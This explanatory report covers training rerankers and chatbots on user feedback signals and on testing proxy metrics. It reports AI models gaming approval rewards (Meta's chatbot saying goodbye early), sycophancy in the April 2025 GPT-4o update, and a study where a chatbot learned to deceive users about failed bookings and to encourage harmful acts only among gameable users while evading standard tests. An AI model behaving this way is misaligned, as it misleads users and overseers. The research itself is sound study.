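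The models' ranking by votes correlated only loosely (0.42) with their ranking by accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. This is weak evidence against the votes, because the accuracy ranking was largely noise. All the models scored between 89% and 93% on 500 questions, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points each way.

### Copying and regenerating as signs of a correct answer

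There is much less evidence on copying and regeneration. No published study appears to have measured how often people copy or regenerate correct answers compared with wrong ones, which are the rates c and w in the formula above. There also appears to be no field study of a deployed passage reranker trained on regeneration. Chai's no-retry label was associated with better retention, but a friendly chatbot has no set of correct answers to check its replies against, so that result can't substitute for such a study.

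The available evidence is a handful of cases that show how each signal can fail. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces a session in which a student works on a statistics question about a null hypothesis, the default assumption that a test tries to reject. The correct choice is (b), that two groups have the same mean. ChatGPT gives (b) several times. The student insists on (a), then resubmits the question unchanged, and ChatGPT switches to (a). After another resubmission, it returns to (b). The student objects again, ChatGPT gives (a), and the exchange ends.

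Under Pistis-RAG's rules, correct answers in this session would be logged as needing revision and the final wrong one as accepted. The student resubmitted the question by hand, which is equivalent to pressing the regenerate button. People regenerate answers that conflict with their beliefs, so regeneration tracks correctness only as well as those beliefs do. It could be quite a good signal when users already know roughly what the answer should be, such as when a programmer asks for familiar code, but it will be worst for users who ask because they don't know the answer.

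Copying doesn't show that anyone read the answer carefully. *Academ-AI* (2024) is a collection of academic papers with signs of undisclosed AI use. Early versions of ChatGPT had a button labelled "Regenerate response", and in 58 cases (11.6% of the collection), authors seem to have pasted that label into their manuscripts along with the text. People who miss two stray words at the end of a passage are unlikely to have checked its facts. The collection includes only papers with such slips, so it can't show how common careless copying is. Some of these authors were also only having their English corrected, so there may have been few facts to check.

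Written complaints are more informative than copies, regenerations or dislikes. If a customer wrote "That's the old policy, mine is damaged", the shop's engineers would know which passage to look at. In the revision tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a significantly larger share of the improvements also concerned substance rather than style when the revisions used feedback.

### Training on correct answers

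The alternative is to reward the reranker when the language model answers correctly. *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RRPO, which needs questions with known answers but no clicks or grades for passages.

For each question, BM25, the word-matching formula that did well on Baidu's data, fetches 100 passages. The reranker gives each one a score, and the training procedure turns the scores into probabilities and draws passages one at a time. After each draw, a language model that stays fixed throughout answers the question from the passages drawn so far. The reward compares this answer with the known one:

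reward = exact match + F1 + hit

Exact match is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. F1 measures how much their words overlap, from 0 to 1. Hit is 1 if the known answer appears somewhere in the reply and −1 if it doesn't.

For the laptop question, the known answer is "14 days". If the reranker draws the current rule first and the model answers "14 days", the reward is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If it draws the old policy page and the model answers "60 days", the reward is 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The half point is for the matching word "days". The reward does not depend on how well the model phrases the false answer or whether a customer would have copied it.

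RRPO also addresses the problem of all the passages in a list sharing one reaction. It collects a reward after every passage and compares it with the reward that the original reranker's own top passages would have earned at the same stage. The effect of a bad first passage therefore shows up immediately instead of being averaged into a score for the whole list. To measure the benefit, Wu and colleagues trained another version with a single reward for the complete list. On AmbigNQ, a set of factual questions, the original reranker had an F1 of 48.55 (out of 100), the single-reward version 49.06 and RRPO 49.67. With three passages per question, the single reward brought no consistent gain. So even a perfectly accurate list-level label, like the one in the Pistis-RAG simulation, loses useful information.

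The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly. HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from several documents. The language model is Qwen2.5-7B, and the reranker is gte, a small public model with about 0.3 billion parameters.

| Passages given to the language model | HotpotQA | AmbigNQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.80 | 3.55 |
| BM25's top passages | 24.23 | 20.33 |
| Chosen by the original reranker | 28.24 | 35.51 |
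| Chosen by the reranker after RRPO | 30.03 | 36.56 |

RRPO raised exact matches by 1.8 and 1.1 points, and repeated training runs gave nearly the same results. F1 rose by 2.0 and 1.1 points, both statistically significant (p < 0.01). These gains are modest compared with the 15 points that an ordinary reranker trained on relevance had already added to BM25 on AmbigNQ, so relevance is a good proxy for usefulness here. With three other rerankers, RRPO raised exact matches on HotpotQA by 0.06 to 1.4 points. One of these rerankers started at 17.03, well below the score for BM25's original ranking, and training raised it only to 18.43.

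The trained reranker also improved the answers of language models it had never worked with, including Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it kept its lead when the researchers reworded the instructions to the model reading the passages. This suggests that it learned which passages are useful, and not just the quirks of the model it was trained against. Training against a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, which makes more mistakes, still produced most of the gain. The benefit was smaller on two harder sets of questions. On one of them, exact matches rose from 26.87% to 27.68% with five passages but fell from 26.46% to 26.36% with three.

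Matching a known answer is also a proxy, though a much closer one than copying. A reply of "two weeks" gets the lowest possible reward when the answer key has "14 days". The model answers 17.8% of HotpotQA's questions correctly with no passages, so some passages get credit for answers the model would have gotten right anyway. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the passages support the answer.

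The larger difficulty is getting the correct answers. HotpotQA and AmbigNQ include them, but a customer who types a new question into a help page doesn't supply one. The shop could write a few hundred questions and answers itself, but it would have to keep them up to date. If the return window changed to 30 days and nobody corrected the answer, training would push the reranker towards the outdated page, the same error that copying produced.

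Many questions also have no short answer to match. Only 19.3% of the prompts in Search Arena asked for a fact. The rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis or help with a task, and for these a team has to rely on expert grades, a language model's judgement of the passages, or what users do with the answer. Correctness training therefore can't replace user feedback across a general assistant. It is more workable to train on known answers where they exist, and to use copies and regenerations mainly to find questions where something may be wrong, so that a person can read the passages.

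## Training on reactions and thumbs at Meta AI and ChatGPT

Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots on feedback from approval buttons. In each case users approved of the new replies, but the replies got worse in other ways. Chai's reward model only chose among finished drafts, whereas Meta and OpenAI changed the language model that writes the replies. Their results are still relevant to rerankers, because both companies learned a score from approval buttons, optimised it and measured the effect on live users. A reranker trained on the same buttons would learn much the same score.

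### Predicting Love reactions at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of replies get one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict these reactions.

Meta chose the heart partly because it correlated with retention. Researchers compared users' feedback on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for factors such as how many messages they had sent. A 10-percentage-point higher heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. This doesn't show that getting more hearts brings users back, since people who enjoy chatbots probably both give more hearts and return more often. Ten points is also a very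 large change for such a rare reaction. If the ratio counts hearts per reply, even the largest gain in Meta's live tests would correspond to about 0.02% higher odds of retention.

The training data contained a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. The researchers raised the share of replies with a heart from 0.1% to 10% so that the model had enough positive examples to learn from. On later conversations, the model scored a reply with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time.

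They then gave the same 10,000 prompts to ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't optimised for hearts, and averaged the predicted scores for each version. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in live reaction rate that Meta had measured in A/B tests. Ten versions is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 0.80 to 0.99.

### More hearts and less helpful replies

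Next, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. They put a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score, learned from expert annotators' preferences, and 0.3 on a safety score, and varied only the weight on the predicted Love score. Over roughly 10,000 rounds, the chatbot wrote four drafts for each prompt and learned from the one that scored highest.

Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

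| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live rate of Love reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Predicted Love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The researchers put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary, but the gaps between scores are more informative. If nobody rescaled the scores after training, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the helpfulness model would prefer a typical baseline reply to one from the 0.1 version about 52% of the time, and to one from the 0.3 version about 56% of the time. Both this loss and the 28% rise in a reaction that only one reply in a thousand receives are modest.

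The 28% gain is solid, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 37%. The interval for the 9.7% gain is 0.7% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although many come from the same users. The 9.7% gain could therefore be chance.

Some of the gain may reflect better conversations. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people may want a warmer tone.

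### Why farewells won

People often give a heart as they leave a chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The user may be thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation, but the label goes to the last message, so the reward model learns to score farewells highly.

Saying goodbye does no harm when the user is leaving anyway. But training rewards the highest-scoring reply to every prompt, including prompts in the middle of a conversation. This is causal Goodhart, because a goodbye can be a sign of a good conversation, but saying it early doesn't make the conversation good. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the 0.3 version said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as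 many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The training method also favored farewells because each of the three scores had its own set of prompts. On the Love prompts, a farewell could beat three drafts that were more useful, with no penalty for being unhelpful.

The word "bye" can't explain much of the rise in hearts, though. If a message containing it is twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the overall rate. Most of the 28% must come from the warmer tone, from farewells that don't use the word, or from shorter conversations. Shorter conversations can inflate the rate because it counts hearts per reply. If a chatbot ends a conversation after eight replies instead of ten and the user still leaves one heart, the rate rises by 25% even though the user is no happier. Han and colleagues don't report conversation length or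 retention for the three versions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### What the 0.95 correlation covered

A high Love score is useful only if it leads to more hearts and if more hearts mean better replies. The 0.95 correlation concerns only the first condition. The reward model still predicted hearts reasonably well under optimisation, even when the replies had become less helpful. The predicted score rose by 18% and 33% in the two trained versions, while live reactions rose by 9.7% and 28%, and both predictions fall within the margins of error.

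The correlation also came from versions that had no particular reason to say goodbye more often. Among them, a higher Love score may well have accompanied better replies in general, and Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated. Training on the score then favoured whatever raised it most easily. As in the gold-model experiments, a proxy that works on ordinary candidates can fail on the ones that strong selection produces. A good record on past experiments is therefore a reason to use a score to compare new models, as Meta proposes to do alongside other checks, but not to optimise it hard.

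One of those other checks must cover factual accuracy, because the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. When the researchers read the replies that had received hearts, they found factual answers that users *perceived* as correct. On the laptop question, a reranker using this score would mostly favor whichever answer sounds nicer.

### Choosing the weight

Meta's remedy was a weight sweep, in which engineers train several versions with different weights on the engagement score, test each on other measures, and keep one that raises engagement with an acceptable decline on those measures. Han and colleagues judged a weight of 0.1 to be well balanced and 0.3 too high, because they saw repeated farewells only at 0.3.

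The figures make 0.1 look less safe than that. More than half of the rise in "bye" had already happened at this weight, and follow-up questions had halved. The sweep also had only two settings above zero, so the best weight could be well below 0.1. Each training run took 256 high-end processors one to two days, which may be why the sweep had so few settings.

A reranker makes the same test much cheaper. Engineers can re-sort logged candidates under twenty different weights without retraining anything, then have experts grade the top results at each weight. Suppose a useful answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for predicted hearts, while a cheerful farewell scores 0.7 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness:

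- Hearts weighted at 0.1: the answer gets 0.65 and the farewell 0.58.
- Hearts weighted at 0.3: the answer gets 0.69 and the farewell 0.76.

The order flips at a weight of 0.2. Han and colleagues suggest a sturdier but untested alternative, which counts the Love score only for replies that are already helpful enough. If the minimum were 0.8, the farewell would rank lower at any weight. This protection depends on how well the helpfulness score measures helpfulness.

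A second team at Meta, which built the company's social chatbots, became more cautious. Nie and colleagues found that people usually give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Users also tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and press it when the final answer arrived, so a model trained on thumbs scored wordy answers above clarifying questions. The scores could also depend on the type of conversation instead of the quality of the reply. Romantic role-play, for example, has a different ratio of positive to negative feedback. The team therefore didn't use these scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, and it didn't use its predictions of whether users would reply either.

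They also set a 65% limit on how often their main reward model, which learned from annotators, scores the new chatbot above the old one. They treat a higher rate as a warning of over-optimisation. V12, which failed in its live test, was well over this limit on users' conversations but won only 43.7% of comparisons on internal conversations. The three later versions stayed within the limit and engagement recovered. One failure is weak evidence for the exact limit, but the disagreement between the two sets of conversations was visible before launch and is probably the more useful warning.

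*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours separately instead of predicting only a positive reaction. Engineers could then see which behaviour the chatbot was exploiting and penalise the chatbot for it. At Meta, separately predicting whether the user would leave might have revealed the problem with the chatbot's farewells.

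### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too agreeable. A reporter for Fortune (2025) who asked for feedback on an outline was told her ideas were "amazing" and "a game-changer". Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it narrowly, as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals that belief. OpenAI's description of the problem was broader and included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

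OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of training on this kind of feedback. The company trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update it describes added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

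Changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.20 points higher than a flattering one on the primary signal. Adding the thumbs signal cuts this lead by 0.12, and so does another change. The honest answer still leads by 0.08 with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.04 and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

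OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't stop the update. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, so part of the launch test repeated the signal used in training. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well on that part of the test.

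The only warning came from expert testers on staff, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They weren't looking for sycophancy specifically, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear from early use. That night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

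### How much the thumbs contributed

OpenAI gives only an early assessment of whether the thumbs signal caused the problem. It says each change "may have played a part" and user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, more bluntly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account gives the weight on thumbs ratings or includes the comparison that would settle the question, between the update and an otherwise identical model trained without those ratings.

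The newsletter Interconnects adds that OpenAI changed both the model and its system prompt in this release, so outsiders can't attribute everything they saw to training. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article excerpted on a personal website, reports that OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of responses. The article credits this training with much of the model's popularity, but early versions showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. This is evidence of a gap between approval and capability, not of harm, since people can have good reasons to prefer a model that is no better at science.

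The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the winning version in the A/B tests won because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. If this second-hand account is right, return visits failed as a signal along with the thumbs, so replacing ratings with return rates isn't a sufficient fix. However, a short test could hardly have shown whether people would still want a flattering assistant months later.

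Meta varied one weight and published the results, so its case is stronger evidence than ChatGPT's of what training on approval does. The ChatGPT case is better evidence about launch decisions, because OpenAI gave users' approval in the A/B test more weight than the only warning it had.

### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced that the company had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but did not explain how. OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back if the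 product is useful. Like Chai's users, they may also come back out of habit or attachment.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the most concrete change. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

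These are large reductions, and the measurement on real traffic makes them more convincing. But the sycophancy score is now an optimised proxy too. OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader that measured the improvement was independent of the one that supplied the reward. If both graders miss the same forms of flattery, GPT-5 could have learned them.

OpenAI still trains part of ChatGPT on user signals. GPT-5 launched with a router that decides which model answers each message, a job similar to a reranker's. OpenAI trains the router on when users switch models and which responses they prefer, but also on measured correctness. Adding correctness is a sensible safeguard because, at least where OpenAI can check the answer, a wrong answer counts against the router's choice of model even if users like it.

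Later tests have moved towards harms that a rating can't reveal. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update made with more than 170 mental health experts. By OpenAI's own figures, the update cut responses that fell short of the desired behaviour in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Alongside the update, OpenAI introduced a test set for emotional reliance on the chatbot. For GPT-5.5, released in 2026, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content, using the mix of conversations people had been having with an earlier model. The same method could estimate sycophancy before launch, when users haven't yet rated the new model.

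### When a few users reward harmful answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) found that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce a model that behaves well with most users and badly with the few who reward it for doing so. This is harder to notice than a model that flatters everyone.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and simulated the users with language models. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only single answers labelled good or bad, which is the form in which companies receive thumbs. They used about 128,000 starting situations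 of four kinds, and harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds in each:

- With users who wanted support for something harmful, such as drug use or violence, the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, since users couldn't see the error.
- With users who were unsure about a risky choice, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
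- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

In those runs, every user's feedback rewarded such answers. For the first kind of conversation, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while other users came across as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and gave the rest appropriate advice. According to Williams and colleagues, the result doesn't depend on telling the model that these users are gullible.

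An invented example shows why so small a group can matter. Ordinary users approve of 80% of sound answers and 10% of harmful ones, while the 2% who are gameable approve of 30% and 90%:

| What the chatbot does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound answers | 79.0% |
| Gives everyone harmful answers | 11.6% |
| Gives harmful answers only to gameable users | 80.2% |

The third policy has the highest approval, so training favours it if the model can tell the groups apart. An A/B test would show a gain of 1.2 points. A personalised reranker could learn the same policy from a user's history, but one that scores only the query and the passage has much less information for telling users apart.

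The obvious safeguards did poorly. Adding standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of making one. Scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change after training on thumbs, and they didn't change at all when 2% of users were gameable. Adding safety data improved some of the test scores without fixing the behaviour.

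The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it would happen with real people. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they concede that one is unrealistic, because the simulated users always enjoy the harmful choice and then rate the chatbot more highly. They also trained until approval stopped rising, whereas a company might stop earlier or give thumbs a small weight among other signals. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same problem. The researchers couldn't easily test real users without exposing them to harm, but they cite a concurrent study which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback can lead models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

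## How to test whether an engagement metric tracks the goal

A bug in an experiment at Bing once gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, explain that people searched again when they couldn't find an answer, and clicked on more ads because the ads looked more relevant next to bad results. Bing's executives judged progress by its share of all web searches and by revenue, so the bug looked like a large improvement on both measures.

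Kohavi and colleagues expected such gains to be temporary, because dissatisfied users eventually switch to a competitor. They point out that a company that trusted these numbers would make its search results worse on purpose.

### Why Bing preferred sessions per user

To find a better measure, the researchers split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

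Bing made sessions per user a key part of its launch criterion, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users doesn't help in an A/B test, because the design fixes the size of each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, since a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they gave up.

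Suppose a user makes 20 queries a month, 2 in each of 10 sessions. A bug that forces the user to make 2.2 queries per session raises the total to 22. If the user then cuts back to 9 sessions, the total falls to 19.8, lower than before the bug. A short test would probably show only the rise.

Sessions per user is still a proxy, and it suits some products better than others. On the electronics shop's help page, more sessions per user would suggest worse answers, because a customer who returns to ask about the same damaged laptop probably didn't get a good answer the first time.

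### Searches that succeed without a click

Click metrics can also count a success as a failure. If the shop's results page shows "Damaged laptops: return within 14 days" under a link, the customer has no reason to open the page. Researchers call this good abandonment.

Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, estimated how common good abandonment was at Google, where users don't click because the results page has already answered their query. They sampled 3,600 queries from the United States, Japan and China after which users neither clicked nor searched again for 24 hours. They judged from each query whether an ideal results page could have answered it. In the United States, the answer was yes or maybe for 54.8% of abandoned mobile queries and 31.8% of those from PCs.

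These figures are upper bounds. When the researchers looked at Google's actual results, the page had clearly or possibly answered about 70% of the answerable mobile queries and 56% of the answerable PC queries. That is roughly 32% of all abandoned mobile queries and 14% of all abandoned PC queries, averaged over the three countries. These lower figures are also approximate, because the researchers had to guess what each user wanted.

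*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that users clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, the written summary Google places above some results, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. This doesn't show that the summaries caused the difference, because they may appear mostly for questions that need no click anyway. When the Pew Research Center reported that people click half as often on pages with summaries, Google objected that the sample of searches was unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*.

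In an experiment described on ProMarket, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen recruited more than 1,000 people in early 2026 and randomly assigned them to ordinary Google Search or a version without AI Overviews. Over two weeks, when an AI Overview appeared, it reduced clicks to outside websites by 39.8% and increased the number of searches without any click by 34.5%. Both groups searched equally often. PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%* reports that the summaries did not improve users' experience of search.

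The results would have looked very bad to a team tracking clicks and very good to a team that counted every search without a click as a success. Search frequency held steady and users' experience did not improve, which support neither conclusion, although a two-week study of this size could miss a small change in how often people search.

Search companies have tried to tell whether users who leave without clicking are satisfied or have given up. Microsoft's *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction* describes how Bing first treated certain page elements as a sign of success and later used a method based on behaviour across the whole session. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) compares a similar measure with sessions per user in 12 experiments. In one test of a ranking model, click measures improved while predicted good abandonment (satisfied users leaving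 without a click) fell. In a test of new ranking weights, a click measure got worse while predicted good abandonment improved, and longer-run engagement didn't contradict the improvement. The paper warns that agreement with sessions per user doesn't prove that either measure captures satisfaction.

### What a surrogate must satisfy

Medical researchers have a similar problem, because a trial may take years to show whether a drug helps patients live longer. They often measure a surrogate instead, an earlier or cheaper outcome that stands in for the one they care about. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) cites the drug aducanumab as a case where the surrogate suggested a benefit and the main outcome showed none.

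The result can be worse than no benefit. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment raises the surrogate, and a higher surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Here is an invented test of a new ranking on the shop's help page, with 1,000 customers in each group:

| | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who clicked | 400 | 600 |
| Solved their problem, among those who clicked | 280 (70%) | 300 (50%) |
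| Solved their problem, among those who didn't click | 180 (30%) | 80 (20%) |
| Solved their problem, all customers | 460 (46%) | 380 (38%) |

Under both rankings, customers who click are more than twice as likely to solve their problem as customers who don't. The new ranking gets 50% more clicks, but 80 fewer customers solve their problem. It moves an inviting general page to the top, so more people open a page that doesn't contain the answer, and people who only read the results page no longer see the 14-day rule.

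A stronger correlation between clicks and solved problems wouldn't rule out the possibility that a new ranking raises clicks while fewer problems get solved. According to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), even knowing that the surrogate (here, clicks) causes better outcomes isn't enough. Opening a page may help the customers who open it, while the new ranking harms them by hiding a better page.

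*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude the paradox. Applied to clicks, they are:

- Under each ranking, customers who click more have outcomes at least as good as those who click less.
- The new ranking raises clicks or leaves them unchanged, across the whole range from light to heavy clickers.
- Among customers who click equally often, those with the new ranking do at least as well as those with the old one.

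In the table, clicks rise, and clickers solve their problem more often than non-clickers. But both groups solve it less often under the new ranking than under the old one. A team can't discover this from click logs. It has to know which customers solved their problem under the new ranking, and it used clicks to avoid collecting that information.

An even stricter requirement is full mediation, meaning that the change affects the goal only through the proxy. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under full mediation in a simple linear model, the effect on the goal is always the effect on the proxy times a fixed number. A team could then estimate that number from past experiments and apply it to the next one. A ranking change can rarely meet this requirement when the proxy is clicks, because it also changes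 which pages people read after clicking.

The average can also hide harm to a minority. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes research on an individual version of the paradox that estimates how many people a treatment could harm even as their surrogate improves. The chatbot that behaved badly only towards the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it raises the same concern.

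### Correlation across users and across experiments

A launch decision depends on what happens when the system changes. Teams often defend a metric by showing that users who score higher on it are also better customers, but this correlation compares different people under the same system. Bibaut and colleagues use clickbait as their example. People who click more may also buy more because they are more interested in the product, but a change that makes titles more tempting can raise clicks and reduce purchases.

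Past experiments provide more relevant evidence. A team records how much the proxy and the goal changed in each experiment, then checks whether the two changes tend to go together across experiments. Meta's correlation of 0.95 came from such a comparison, but with hearts as the goal instead of helpfulness.

Past experiments are useful only if the next one resembles them. A company that has never tested tempting titles has no evidence about how they affect sales, however many other experiments it has run.

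### Why shared noise misleads

Measured changes differ from true changes because chance affects which users end up in each group. If the users who get the new ranking happen to be more enthusiastic, both clicks and return visits will look higher, even if the ranking affected neither. Across many experiments with small true effects, these chance differences can make a useless proxy look good.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, illustrate this with 1,500 simulated experiments. The true effects on the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.2, while the noise had twice the variance of the true effects and a correlation of 0.7. The measured effects would then have an expected correlation of:

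(0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 2) / (1 + 2) = 0.53

With the same noise, a true correlation of −0.3 would appear as about +0.37, so a team could adopt a harmful proxy because its own experiments seemed to support it. The simulation exaggerates the problem, but Tripuraneni and colleagues found noise correlations of about 0.6 for many real metrics.

Adding more experiments of the same size doesn't help, since each brings the same kind of error. Larger experiments do help, because the noise shrinks as the number of users grows. For experiments with n users split evenly between two versions, Bibaut and colleagues give the relationship as:

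covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + (4/n) × covariance across users

Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. A company can estimate the last term precisely from its whole user base and subtract it. It can also split the users in each experiment at random, then measure the change in the proxy on one half and the change in the goal on the other. If one half happens to have more enthusiasts, that doesn't affect the measurement on the other half.

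Bibaut and colleagues plotted changes in a long-term metric against changes in a short-term one for 96 comparisons from past Netflix experiments. The slope was about 50% steeper with one million users per experiment than with 15 million, so the smaller experiments made the short-term metric look more valuable than it was. Subtracting the noise cut the typical error in the covariance by about 63%. The researchers measured that error against their own corrected estimate from the full experiments, so the test was not fully independent.

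### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A proxy must agree with the goal and also move enough for an experiment to detect. Tripuraneni and colleagues combine the two requirements in one number, the correlation between the proxy's *measured* effect and the goal's *true* effect:

proxy quality = true correlation / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose return visits have a true correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but in a small experiment their noise ratio (noise variance divided by the variance of true effects) is 8. Their quality is 0.8/√9 = 0.27. Clicks have a true correlation of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.5, so their quality is 0.5/√1.5 = 0.41. With a hundred times as many users, both noise ratios fall by a factor of 100. Return visits then score 0.77 and clicks 0.50, so the team should switch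 from clicks to return visits.

The researchers applied the method to 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, using three short-term metrics that experts considered relevant to long-term satisfaction. They combined the metrics into a blend whose weights changed with the size of each experiment, and tested it on experiments they had not used to set the weights:

| Metric | Share of tests with a significant change | Agreement with long-term decisions | Proxy quality |
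|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 6% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Metric 2 | 37% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Metric 3 | 17% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Blend | 18% | 0.67 | 0.30 |

The agreement score goes up when the metric and the long-term outcome both changed significantly in the same direction, and goes down when they changed in opposite directions. Metric 3 was almost useless, although experts had thought it sensible.

Even the carefully built blend was only a weak predictor of the goal. Under the paper's assumptions, including normally distributed effects that average zero, a quality of 0.30 means that the measured change in the proxy has the same sign as the true change in the goal about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Teams usually act only on statistically significant changes, which should be more reliable.

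Companies can also use past experiments to test their rules for deciding what to launch. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past A/B tests to estimate how much its main goal metric would have gained under several rules. One rule was to launch whichever version had the largest significant gain on the existing proxy, and another relied on a new proxy. The rule using the new proxy had the higher estimated gain, and Netflix adopted that proxy.

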